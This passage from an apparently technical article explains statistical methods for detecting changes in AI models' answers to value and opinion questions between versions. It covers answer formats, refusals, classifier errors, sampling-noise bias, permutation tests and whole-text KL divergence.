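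Dividing by that tiny total still produces five probabilities that add up to one. But averaged over three Qwen3 models, the resulting forecasts scored 0.49 at separating the questions that a reader got right from those it got wrong, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Starting the reply for the model with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the score to 0.62. A prompt that quotes a survey question along with the survey's own instructions could fail in the same way.

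As a check, Guo and colleagues propose reporting the total probability of the permitted options before rescaling, which they call the option mass. They flag a median below 0.5. In the earlier example with the digits 1 to 5, version A had an option mass of 0.90. If an update lowered this to 0.30, the rescaled distributions would describe 90% of the old version's replies but only 30% of the new one's, and the replies left out might well be refusals.

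Rescaled probabilities can be informative even when the option mass is low. In another of the team's tests, the words "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million, yet their rescaled probabilities still predicted fairly well whether a model's answer was correct. The only way to tell whether the probabilities are informative is to compare them with what they are supposed to measure, which for value questions is the written answers.

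### Collapse onto one answer

Sampling many answers avoids the first-token problem, but post-trained models often put nearly all their probability on one answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tests this by stating the target distribution in the prompt. GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls when told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. When asked for the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30.

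The same gap appears with opinions. In the study, GPT-4o answered 100 OpinionQA questions in the role of 100 different people, and its pooled answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from real respondents' answers. When a single call asked the model to estimate the public's answers instead, the average distance fell to 0.22.

Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. On some of the made-up tasks, the two highest log probabilities differed by more than 14 nats. Restoring a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

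Post-training makes the collapse worse. The study followed OLMo 2 through its released checkpoints and measured the average total variation between five prescribed distributions and what the model produced:

| OLMo 2 checkpoint | Average total variation from the prescribed distribution |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After preference optimization | 0.411 |
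| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

Additional training alone doesn't cause this. A version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further training on code scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540. These scores come from tasks such as imitating a fair coin, so they don't measure how strongly answers to value questions collapse at each stage. The direction of the change is probably the same for value questions, because probabilities also become concentrated in other tasks. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gives its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems, whereas its base model spreads probability much more widely.

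This collapse onto one answer complicates any comparison between checkpoints. Suppose a base model supports a policy in 70% of its answers and the fine-tuned model supports it every time. The total variation is 0.30, but the majority answer is the same, and the model may only have become more consistent. After the collapse, the model's underlying probabilities can shift a long way without changing any sampled answer, until the most likely answer changes and the total variation jumps from near 0 to near 1.

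Asking each version to describe a distribution instead may not show whether the model's own position has shifted. Models describe distributions well, but in the OpinionQA test they were estimating how Americans answer. That estimate could change because the new version knows more about opinion polls.

A better remedy is to vary the prompt. The study randomized the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona, which lowered the total variation distance between the model's answers and those of real respondents from 0.46 to 0.36. Two versions being compared should get the same set of variations. The distributions then show how each version answers across many wordings of a question, which is arguably more interesting than how it answers one.

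### The same questions in three formats

In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked three small models 158 gender-related OpinionQA questions in three formats. The closed format was ordinary multiple choice. In the Likert format, each option became a statement, and the model rated how strongly it agreed. In the open format, the model wrote freely, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, matched each reply to one of the original options. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence, with base-2 logarithms) between the models' answers and those of the US public.

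| Model | Closed | Likert | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.408 | 0.305 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.407 | 0.220 | 0.475 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.495 | 0.202 | 0.548 |

Gemma is furthest from the public in the closed and open formats and closest to it in the Likert format. (The paper's text places the open format between the other two, but its detailed results show the largest distances there for all three models.)

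Part of the reversal comes from how Merzlyakova and colleagues turned Likert ratings into a distribution. They averaged the agreement ratings for each option and rescaled the averages to add up to one. A model that half agrees with every statement therefore gets an even distribution, which is rarely very far from a divided public's answers. They acknowledge that this partly explains the low distances.

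The table also shows how much error a change of format can cause. Jensen–Shannon distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so Gemma's closed and Likert distributions must be at least 0.495 − 0.202 = 0.29 apart on average. For Mistral's closed and open distributions, the minimum is 0.10. Someone who measured an old version in one format and its successor in another could find a distance of this size even if the two models were identical.

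The format also affects how often a model gives a definite answer. The team gave the same three models short scenarios that test for gender stereotypes, some of which don't contain enough information to answer the question. In these ambiguous scenarios, Mistral was the most biased of the three in multiple choice, with a score of 16.4 out of 100, and the least biased in free text, with 1.4. The share of its answers that amounted to "unknown" rose from 64% in multiple choice to 98% in free text. Mistral may have been equally prone to stereotypes in both formats and scored lower in free text only because it gave fewer definite answers.

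### What merging categories hides

Free text doesn't determine how many categories to use. A researcher might sort replies into five degrees of agreement or only into support, neutral and oppose. Merging categories can never raise KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence or total variation, because processing two distributions in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart (the data-processing inequality).

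Merging two categories cannot increase total variation, because it adds their differences together, and these partly cancel if one category grew while the other shrank. It cannot increase KL or Jensen–Shannon either, because a coarse label gives no more evidence about which version wrote an answer than a fine label does.

Suppose 0.10 of a model's probability moves from "agree" to "strongly agree". Total variation is 0.10 with five answer categories, but zero with three if both answers count as "support". A zero therefore shows only that the probabilities of the chosen categories didn't change, and answers may still have shifted within them. A positive value is more informative, because splitting the categories further can't reduce it.

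Merging categories removes less of the measured shift between versions A and B on the question about scarce jobs. With three categories, A becomes (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) and B becomes (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). Total variation stays at 0.20 because no differences cancel. The KL divergence of B from A falls from 0.105 to 0.088 nats.

The normalized Wasserstein distance, however, can rise after merging, because merging also shortens the scale. For A and B, it was 0.10 on five options. After merging, they are 0.30 steps apart on a two-step scale, so the normalized distance rises by half, to 0.15, even though the answers are the same.

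The boundaries between categories matter as much as the number of categories. Suppose the old version always answers "yes" to a question about euthanasia and the new one always answers "yes, with strict safeguards". The total variation distance between them is 0 if the classifier is told to count qualified support as "support", and 1 if it is told to count it as "neutral". Either rule is acceptable, but a study needs to state which one it used.

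A catch-all category can also hide a change. In the open format, Merzlyakova and colleagues used "refused" for explicit refusals, neutral positions that had no matching option, and replies that missed the question. Asking Mistral to explain its reasoning cut such answers from 116 to 44, but we can't tell from the label alone which of the three kinds decreased. Sorting answers into fine categories and merging them later is safer, because splitting a coarse category requires going back to the text.

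### Errors made by the classifier

Classifiers vary widely in accuracy. For *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues needed to identify which option a model had chosen in a written reply. Simple text matching was right 55% of the time. Mistral 7B was right 35% of the time without examples, 72% with four examples, and 99% after training on about a thousand replies the team had labelled by hand. Judging the stance of an essay-like answer is likely to be harder.

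With two categories, the effect of errors is easy to calculate. Let *s* be the true share of supportive answers, *a* the share of supportive answers that the classifier labels correctly, and *b* the share of all other answers that it labels correctly. The measured share consists of the supportive answers it catches and the other answers it mislabels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation:

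measured share = a × s + (1 − b) × (1 − s) = (a + b − 1) × s + (1 − b)

If *a* and *b* are the same for both versions, the last term cancels when one measured share is subtracted from the other:

measured change = (a + b − 1) × true change

With a = 0.90 and b = 0.95, the factor is 0.85. If true support rises from 40% to 60%, the measured share rises from 39% to 56%, so a 20-point change is measured as 17 points. Total variation shrinks by the same factor, because with two categories it equals the size of the change in either share.

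These values are realistic. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. It correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, which gives a factor of 0.84.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends removing the bias by solving the relation for *s*, which gives *s* = (measured share − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1). In the example, (0.39 − 0.05) / 0.85 recovers the true 0.40. The division also magnifies random error, by about 18% here and by much more with a poor classifier.

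Consistent errors of this kind make a change look smaller. Replacing the classifier between measurements is more dangerous, because it can show a change that didn't happen. Suppose a model supports a policy in exactly half its answers, both before and after an update. The old classifier, with a = 0.90 and b = 0.95, measures 47.5% support. A new classifier, with a = 0.97 and b = 0.85, measures 56%. Support seems to have risen by 8.5 points, although the model's answers haven't changed and both classifiers are fairly good.

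The remedy is to keep the original text and relabel both versions' answers with the same classifier. This is especially important when the classifier is a commercial model that its provider may update or retire.

Even one fixed classifier may make different errors on different models' answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge whether two other models had answered biology questions correctly. The factor a + b − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's, which is barely better than guessing. Correcting both models' scores with error rates from only one of them can reverse the sign of the difference between the scores, and in Fiedler's data it did so with apparently high confidence.

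Two versions of one assistant are probably more alike than Qwen and Gemma, but updates often change a model's style. Suppose the new version expresses support more cautiously, so the classifier recognizes 80% of its supportive answers instead of 90%. If true support stays at 50%, the measured share of supportive answers falls from 47.5% to 42.5%. The safest approach is to label a sample of answers from each version by hand and check whether the error rates match. Fiedler recommends such a check before applying one correction to several models.

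### Refusals

Researchers can count refusals as a category of their own, or they can drop them and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Suppose an old version has two possible successors, D and E:

| | Support | Oppose | Refuse | Total variation from old, refusals counted | Total variation from old, refusals dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | – | – |
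| Version D | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Version E | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

D has changed more than E if refusals count, but E has changed twice as much as D if they don't. The direction of D's change also depends on this choice. Support falls from 45% to 36% of all answers but rises from 50% to 60% of the answers that take a side. A study should therefore report the share of refusals alongside whichever distance it uses.

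Dropping a category can increase total variation, which merging it with another category cannot do. For Version E, total variation rises from 0.18 to 0.20 when the category is dropped.

Whether refusals are counted sometimes depends on the measure. Merzlyakova and colleagues include refusals in the Jensen–Shannon distance but leave them out of the Wasserstein distance. If the two distances lead to different conclusions about a pair of versions, a change in refusals is one possible reason.

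Refusals can also affect value scores that don't explicitly include them. *Where do LLM values come from*, a study of Olmo 3 7B, uses a test of 43,960 requests that each bring two of 265 values into conflict. For every request, the test has sample responses that range from strongly opposing a value to strongly favouring it. A language model compares the tested model's reply with these samples to decide which value the reply favours more, and a statistical model turns these judgements into a score for each value.

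For some values, the sample responses that most strongly favour the value are usually refusals. A model can show respect for intellectual property by refusing to copy a protected work. The study calculated how often this happened for each value and compared the rates with the value scores of 12 leading models. Claude models scored high on the values that refusals express, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored low on them. Much of a model's apparently detailed value profile may therefore reflect how readily it refuses.

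This also affects how to interpret earlier results. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks copyright protection very highly and Grok 4 does not. The difference could reflect how much weight the models give to copyright, or just how often they decline requests.

The same pattern appeared in the Olmo study as the model went through training. Values related to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning, whose data included examples of refusing harmful requests, and fell during preference optimization. Reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that software could check. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a related paper by Sun, Conmy and Engels, attributes most of the change during preference optimization to a lower tendency to refuse. The apparent shifts in dozens of separate values may therefore mostly reflect a single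 change in how often the model refuses.

Refusing may itself express values, since a model that cares more about preventing harm should turn down more dangerous requests. The Olmo study offers some support for this. It rebuilt the test with requests that were unlikely to be refused and sample responses that contained no refusals. The value scores were still related to how strongly each value had been tied to refusing in the original test, though less closely. Refusals therefore seem to be part of a broader tendency toward caution that also shows in the answers a model does give.

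## How much apparent change is sampling noise

If version A answers the question about scarce jobs in two batches of 20, "agree" might come up three times in the first batch and five times in the second, even if the classifier makes no mistakes. Because a divergence can't be negative, these chance differences always push the result above zero and never cancel out.

### How large the bias is

The size of the bias in the Jensen–Shannon divergence follows from entropy, H = −Σ P(i) × ln P(i), which measures how widely answers are spread over the options. *Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Stewart, 2019) shows that the divergence is the entropy of the midpoint of the two distributions minus the average of their entropies.

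A small sample tends to look less spread out than the distribution it came from, partly because rare answers may be missing. For K options and n answers, the entropy is too low by about (K − 1)/(2n) nats on average, a result that *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) traces to work from the 1950s. When a model is compared with itself, the midpoint rests on 2n answers, so its entropy is too low by only half as much. The divergence therefore comes out too high:

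average JS of a model from itself ≈ (K − 1)/(2n) − (K − 1)/(4n) = (K − 1)/(4n)

With five options and 20 answers per batch, the expected divergence from sampling noise alone is 0.05 nats, about twice the true divergence of 0.026 between A and B. With 200 answers per batch, it is 0.005.

K should count only the options the model uses, because the main term of the bias depends on how many options have a nonzero probability (Paninski, 2003, *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*). A model that always gives the same answer has no sampling noise, and one that nearly always does has very little. The noise floor therefore differs from question to question, and the formula overstates it where post-training has concentrated the answers on one option.

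Total variation needs a different calculation. If an option has probability p, the difference between its shares in two batches of n answers has a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)/n), and its average size is about 0.8 times that. Half the sum of these averages over A's five options is the average total variation, which is 0.24 for 20 answers per batch and 0.075 for 200. The calculation for the Wasserstein distance is similar but uses cumulative shares.

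| Average measured distance | A and A, 20 answers each | A and B, 20 answers each | A and A, 200 answers each | A and B, 200 answers each | True distance of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Total variation | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Wasserstein distance (steps) | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

These figures are approximate. For A with 20 answers, exact calculations give a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.058 nats instead of 0.050, and a total variation of 0.23 instead of 0.24. With either total variation figure, two batches of 20 answers from an unchanged model typically differ by more than the true difference between A and B. Collecting ten times as many answers makes the noise ten times smaller for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but only about three times smaller for total variation and Wasserstein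 distance. Without smoothing, the average KL divergence between two such batches is infinite, because there is always some chance that an answer in one batch is missing from the other.

The same problem affects the dissimilarity index, which has the same formula as total variation. Sociologists use it to measure segregation by comparing how two groups of people are distributed over schools or neighbourhoods. *More Reliable Inference for the Dissimilarity Index of Segregation* (Allen, Burgess and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with 20 people, two of them from a minority, who are each equally likely to end up in any of four places. The index averages 0.56, although there is no systematic segregation. Mazza and Punzo (2015) proved that the index's bias is never negative.

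### Averaging over questions

Adding more questions doesn't remove the bias, because every question contributes its own overestimate. D’Haultfœuille and Rathelot (2017) call the equivalent problem in workplace studies small-unit bias. Even if all firms hire minority workers with the same probability, the minority share varies between firms because each has a limited number of employees. A segregation index therefore overstates segregation, and including more firms of the same size doesn't correct it.

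Adding more questions narrows the spread of the average divergence but doesn't bring it closer to zero. With five options and 20 answers, the divergence of an unchanged model from itself has a standard deviation of about 0.035 nats on a single question. Averaged over 500 independent questions, the standard deviation falls to 0.0016, but the average stays at about 0.05. That is some 30 standard errors above zero, so a test of whether the average divergence is zero would give overwhelming evidence of a change even though the model is the same.

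### Measuring the floor with a second batch

The simplest remedy is to question the old version twice and the new version once. The distance between the two old batches is the noise floor, and the distance between an old batch and the new one should be clearly larger than that to count as a real change. Vasilyev measured this noise in chatbots by immediately repeating each prompt in a fresh chat.

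All batches need to be the same size. Splitting 20 old answers into two batches of ten would double the Jensen–Shannon noise floor to about 0.10 nats and could hide a real change. A second batch from the new version is also useful, because a version with more varied answers has a higher floor.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, measured a sampling-noise floor for human survey answers. They trained models to predict how groups of Americans answer OpinionQA questions, and also compared the human answers with those of groups resampled from the same respondents. The resampled groups had an average normalized Wasserstein distance of 0.031 from the original answers, compared with 0.094 for the best model and 0.178 for a uniform guess. Without the floor, a reader might take zero as the target and overestimate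 how much the best model could still improve.

Subtracting the floor from the measured distance works fairly well for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Stewart's general formula, which also covers two different distributions, gives a bias of 0.051 nats for A and B with 20 answers each, almost the same as the 0.050 for A compared with itself. Subtracting 0.050 from the average measured value of 0.076 gives the true value, 0.026.

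Subtracting the noise floor from the measured total variation greatly underestimates the true shift. The average measured value for A and B is 0.30, so subtracting the floor of 0.24 leaves 0.06, less than a third of the true 0.20. When two versions differ on an option, noise shrinks the measured difference about as often as it enlarges it, so the upward bias is smaller than the floor. It is better to report the measured total variation and its floor side by side.

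### Permutation tests

A permutation test gives the probability that an unchanged model would produce a distance as large as the one observed. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses one to compare a model's responses to an original and an altered prompt. For two versions and many questions, the steps are:

1. Compute the divergence between the two versions on each question and average the results.
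2. For each question, pool the answers of both versions and deal them at random into two batches of the original sizes.
3. Compute the average divergence between these shuffled batches.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Find the share of all results, including the original one, that are at least as large as the original. This is the p-value.

If the model has not changed, the labels "old" and "new" are interchangeable, so the original result should look like any of the shuffled ones. The shuffled batches are the same sizes as the real ones, so they have much the same upward bias. The test needs no formula for the noise and works with any of the measures, though KL divergence needs smoothing first.

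The Jensen–Shannon divergence allows a shortcut, because Stewart shows that its estimates, once scaled, approximately follow a chi-squared distribution when the two underlying distributions are equal. For two batches of n answers each, one multiplies the divergence in nats by 4n and looks up the result with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The 40 answers used earlier to illustrate smoothing had a divergence of 0.072 nats. An unchanged model would produce a value at least that large about 22% of the time, so those answers are not evidence of a change, even though they came from versions A and B.

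With 20 answers per version, the divergence on a five-option question must reach about 0.12 nats to pass the usual 5% threshold. Detecting a shift like the one from A to B on a single question 80% of the time takes about 120 answers from each version. The shortcut is less accurate when some options have only a few answers, so a permutation test is safer in that case.

### Correcting the estimate

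One can also try to remove the bias from the estimate itself. The Miller–Madow correction adds (m − 1)/(2n) to each estimated entropy, where m is the number of options that appear in the sample. A's batch contains four options, while B's batch and the 40 pooled answers each contain five. The corrected divergence is 0.072 + 0.050 − ½(0.075 + 0.100) = 0.035 nats, much closer to the true 0.026. Some of that improvement is luck, since the noise on a single question is about as large as the result.

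After correction, the estimated divergence for an unchanged model will often be negative, even though a true divergence cannot be. These negative estimates have to stay in the average, because replacing them with zeros would bring back part of the bias.

The correction is also incomplete. With 20 answers per batch, it reduces the average divergence between batches from version A from 0.058 nats to about 0.014. One reason is that a small sample often misses an option, which makes m too low.

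Stewart instead uses the jackknife, which recomputes the divergence with each answer left out in turn and uses the results to estimate how much the bias depends on the sample size, n. Correcting for this leaves a bias proportional to 1/n² rather than 1/n.

Another approach, the bootstrap correction, simulates new batches from the observed distributions and subtracts the average increase in the distance. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) notes that this is possible for the Jensen–Shannon divergence because it is always finite. But Allen and colleagues expect the method to work poorly for their index when samples are small and the true distance is close to zero, as expected when a model has hardly changed. The simulation treats the observed distance, which sampling noise tends to inflate, as the true one. Because the bias is smaller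 at larger distances, the correction then subtracts too little.

Paninski shows that the common corrections to entropy estimates can't make up for having too few answers per category. If the number of categories grows in proportion to the number of answers, the corrected estimates stay biased however many answers one collects. Suppose a model's replies fall into 1,000 equally likely categories. The true entropy is 6.9 nats, but the uncorrected estimate from 20 answers can't exceed ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and the Miller–Madow correction adds less than half a nat. Standard confidence intervals don't reveal this bias, because the estimates hardly vary and are all wrong by a similar amount. The bias is a good reason to use five categories instead of several hundred.

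Word frequencies are especially difficult to compare because most words are rare. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) finds that the bias shrinks more slowly than 1/n for such distributions, and that Miller's correction does not change the rate.

### Intervals that resample whole questions

A bootstrap over questions estimates how much the average change might differ on another set of questions, which a permutation test does not show. From a set of 100 questions, the computer draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and averages their divergences. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages forms a 95% confidence interval.

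Resampling should draw whole questions, each with all its wordings and their answers, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. Suppose a study asks 100 questions in five wordings each. If the five wordings of a question always shift together, the 500 prompts contain only as much information as 100. A confidence interval that treats all 500 as independent is too narrow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

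Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used 290 altered models to test methods for detecting changes in models. They had made all 290 from five originals, so they resampled the originals as well as the altered models. The 95% interval for their method's overall score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ran from 0.864 to 0.958, which is fairly wide for so many tests.

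Answers to questions on the same topic may also shift together. Resampling whole topics would account for this and better reflect the uncertainty in applying the result to a new topic, but the interval would be rough because V-PRISM has only 11 topics.

The bootstrap over questions doesn't remove the upward bias, because every resampled average contains it. One solution is to first calculate an excess for each question, which is the distance between the old and new versions minus the distance between two batches of answers from the old version. If nothing has changed, the excess averages zero, and its bootstrap interval should usually include zero. There is no need to resample the individual answers too, because the variation between questions already includes their noise, and resampling them would add a second round of it.

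A confidence interval reflects only the sources of variation included in its calculation. Czolgowski and Iyasele resampled their human respondents 1,000 times but did not resample the 100 queries behind each model's distribution, which they regard as a fixed experimental quantity rather than a sample. That is hard to defend when comparing two versions, since another 100 queries to the same model would give a slightly different distribution.

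### Testing hundreds of questions

Researchers often want to know which answers changed, not just whether the average did. If they test 500 questions separately at the 5% level, an unchanged model will produce about 25 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0001 here. Czolgowski and Iyasele used this correction when they tested whether fine-tuning had reduced Bielik's mismatch with survey respondents, and obtained a p-value of 0.002 after correction.

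The stricter threshold makes the test less sensitive. With 200 answers per version and five options, a question needs a divergence of 0.029 nats instead of 0.012 to count as changed. The test would detect a true shift like the one from A to B only about half the time. A permutation test also needs at least 9,999 shuffles to produce a p-value as low as 0.0001.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions rather than the chance of any false alarm. It sorts the 500 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/500, the second with 0.05 × 2/500, and so on. If the 40th is the last to fall below its threshold, the first 40 questions are flagged, and no more than about two of them are expected to be false alarms. This procedure seems better for finding questions to examine more closely.

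Ranking questions by measured distance is risky for a related reason, because the top of the list will contain many questions with unusually large noise. Czolgowski and Iyasele avoided this when looking for the groups of people each model matched worst. They ranked groups by the lower end of the confidence interval, so a small group could not reach the top through a single noisy estimate.

### What a null result can hide

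A result may be non-significant only because there were too few answers. Suppose the old and new versions both support a policy in half of their 20 answers. The estimated change is zero, but its 95% interval runs from −31 to +31 percentage points. With 200 answers each, the interval still runs from −10 to +10. A finding of "no significant change" is therefore not very reassuring unless we also know how large a change the study could have missed.

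An equivalence test can show that any change between two versions is too small to matter. Researchers first decide how large a change would matter, for instance 5 percentage points. They can then call the versions equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −5 and +5 points. The level is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5% each. In the example, this takes about 540 answers from each version, even if the observed change is zero.

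The detection limit for an average divergence is the smallest shift that the permutation test finds in, say, 80% of simulations. Each simulation starts with the old version's distributions and moves a known amount of probability on every question. It then draws one batch of answers from the original distributions and another from the shifted ones, and runs the test. The limit is roughly 0.15 nats for a single five-option question with 20 answers, and about 0.004 nats for 500 independent questions that all shift by the same amount. A large question set is therefore very useful once the test accounts for the bias, although it is much better for detecting small shifts on many questions than a large shift on one.

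### What the baseline has to include

A baseline is only fair if it varies everything that also varies between the real measurements. Five sources of variation matter most:

| Source | How to include it in the baseline | Do exact log probabilities remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of answers | Collect a second batch from the same version | Yes, unless the model reasons before answering |
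| Wording | Use the same wordings for both versions, or draw new ones for every batch | No |
| Order of the options | Use the same orders for both versions, or draw new ones for every batch | No |
| Hardware and server load | Collect batches at different times | No |
| Classifier | Label each batch in a separate run | Yes, because there is no text to sort |

Wording and option order can distort a permutation test. Suppose each run chooses one random order of the options and uses it for all 20 answers. If the order affects the answers, two runs of the same model will differ more than two sets of independent answers would. Shuffling individual answers does not account for this, so the test will report changes too often. Researchers can either give both versions the same set of orders or collect many runs and shuffle whole runs.

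A same-model baseline compares two batches of answers from the same version, so it already accounts for the classifier's random errors. But it can't show whether the classifier misreads the new version's style more often than the old one's. Finding such errors requires labelling a sample from each version by hand.

Using log probabilities removes the largest source of noise, but they still vary slightly. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly for two weeks, and the log probabilities of the next token fluctuated around their averages. They explain that the server processes each request together with others, which slightly affects the calculation, and that successive requests may go to different hardware. If each of version A's five log probabilities fluctuated with a standard deviation of 0.05, its average Jensen–Shannon divergence from itself would be about 0.0005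 nats, a hundredth of the floor for 20 sampled answers.

With so little noise, Chauvin and colleagues could detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. They compared ten responses from an original model with ten from an altered copy, using a permutation test on the average log probabilities. They also ran 1,000 comparisons of each original with itself to see how large the differences would be without any change.

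With a test this sensitive, almost any real update will be statistically significant, so the size of the shift is much more informative than the p-value. The test also can't distinguish a model update from a change in the hardware or software that runs the model. And since the prompt was only the letter "x", a positive result doesn't show whether the model would answer even one value question differently.

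## Comparing whole outputs without sorting them

Sorting replies into a few categories discards most of what a model wrote. The alternative is to treat each whole reply as a separate outcome. Replies rarely repeat word for word, so counting them doesn't work. Researchers instead use the probabilities that the models assign to whole texts or, if they can see only the texts, measure how similar the texts are.

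### KL divergence between whole texts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, so the KL formula applies to whole texts just as it does to five survey options. Nobody can add up all the terms, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹²⁵⁰ different replies of 250 tokens. But sampling gives an estimate:

1. Sample a reply from the new version.
2. Calculate the logarithm of its probability under each version.
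3. Subtract the old version's value from the new version's.
4. Repeat this for many replies and average the differences.

The result is the KL divergence with the new version as the first argument. The method requires probabilities from both versions, which are available for open checkpoints but usually not for commercial models.

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the difference for a reply splits into one term per token:

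ln(P_new(reply) / P_old(reply)) = Σ ln(p_new(token) / p_old(token))

Suppose the new version answers a question about the death penalty with "I oppose it", and each word is one token:

| | I | oppose | it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the new version | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Probability under the old version | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Log-ratio (nats) | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |

The log-ratio of the whole reply is 0.79 nats, and nearly all of it comes from "oppose". This breakdown shows where in a reply the versions diverge, but it only works if both split text into the same tokens.

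A single sampled token gives a noisy estimate of the KL divergence at its position. Suppose that, after "I", the probability of "oppose" rises from 20% in the old version to 40% in the new one, the probability of "support" falls from 50% to 30%, and every other word keeps the same probability. The term for this position is then 0.69 if the sample contains "oppose", −0.51 if it contains "support", and 0 otherwise. Averaging these values, weighted by the new version's probabilities, gives 0.12, the exact KL divergence at that position. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) recommends using the exact value at every position, and proves that the resulting estimate is still correct on average and never noisier than the one from sampled tokens alone.

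This estimate has almost no noise floor, because every log-ratio is close to zero if the model hasn't changed.

Whole-text KL also limits how far a model's stance can have moved, because sorting replies into support, neutral and oppose merges categories, and merging can't raise KL. If the replies to a question have a whole-text KL of 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that the share of "support" has moved by at most 10 percentage points. But at 2 nats the inequality no longer rules out even a complete reversal, and a 200-token reply reaches 2 nats with an average difference of only 0.01 nats per token. A whole-text KL near zero therefore means the stance has barely moved, but a large one could come entirely from changes in wording.

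Developers often penalize the same quantity during preference optimization. Training maximizes the reward minus a constant times the model's KL divergence from its starting checkpoint, which discourages strange text that happens to score well. A small KL between the starting and trained checkpoints therefore partly reflects the size of the constant. The penalty also doesn't distinguish between changes in opinion and changes in phrasing.

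### What whole-text KL has shown

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (*Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, 2025) compared models without sampling from them. They calculated the log probability that each model assigns to the same 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large public training dataset, and estimated the KL divergence between models from how these values differ. Many of the comparisons involve Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints. The divergence is measured in bits per byte of text, where a byte is roughly one English character.

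| Models compared | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Pythia 410M after 10,000 and 11,000 training steps | 0.069 |
| Pythia 410M after 100,000 and 101,000 training steps | 0.023 |
| Pythia 410M trained with different random seeds | 0.11 |
| Pythia 410M and Pythia 6.9B | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 models and their fine-tuned versions (median) | 0.20 |
| Random pairs of Llama 3 models (median) | 0.66 |

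Two training runs that differ only in their random seed end up further apart than neighbouring checkpoints from the later part of one run. Even the smallest value in the table, 0.023 bits per byte, adds up to about 16 nats over 1,000 characters. That is eight times the 2 nats at which Pinsker's inequality can no longer rule out a complete reversal of stance.

Kishino and colleagues also found that, late in training, Pythia's weights kept drifting much like a random walk, while its log probabilities moved away from their starting values far more slowly. A large change in the weights is therefore poor evidence of a large change in what the model writes. The KL values depend on the choice of texts, as the team acknowledges, and they were computed on passages from the Pile rather than on answers to value questions.

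KL divergence is more informative if it predicts something people care about. One candidate is forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during further training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned dozens of copies of a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. They measured each copy's KL divergence from the base model on the new task, and its performance on unrelated benchmarks. A curve based on KL alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and 96% in a much simpler experiment with images of digits. (They put the base model first in the formula, whereas the penalty in preference optimization usually puts the new model first, so the two sets of numbers aren't interchangeable.)

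*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. Across its models, training methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation, and a larger KL didn't always mean more forgetting. Both studies looked at abilities, and KL may predict changes in value answers even less well, since stances on contested questions are a small part of what a model writes.

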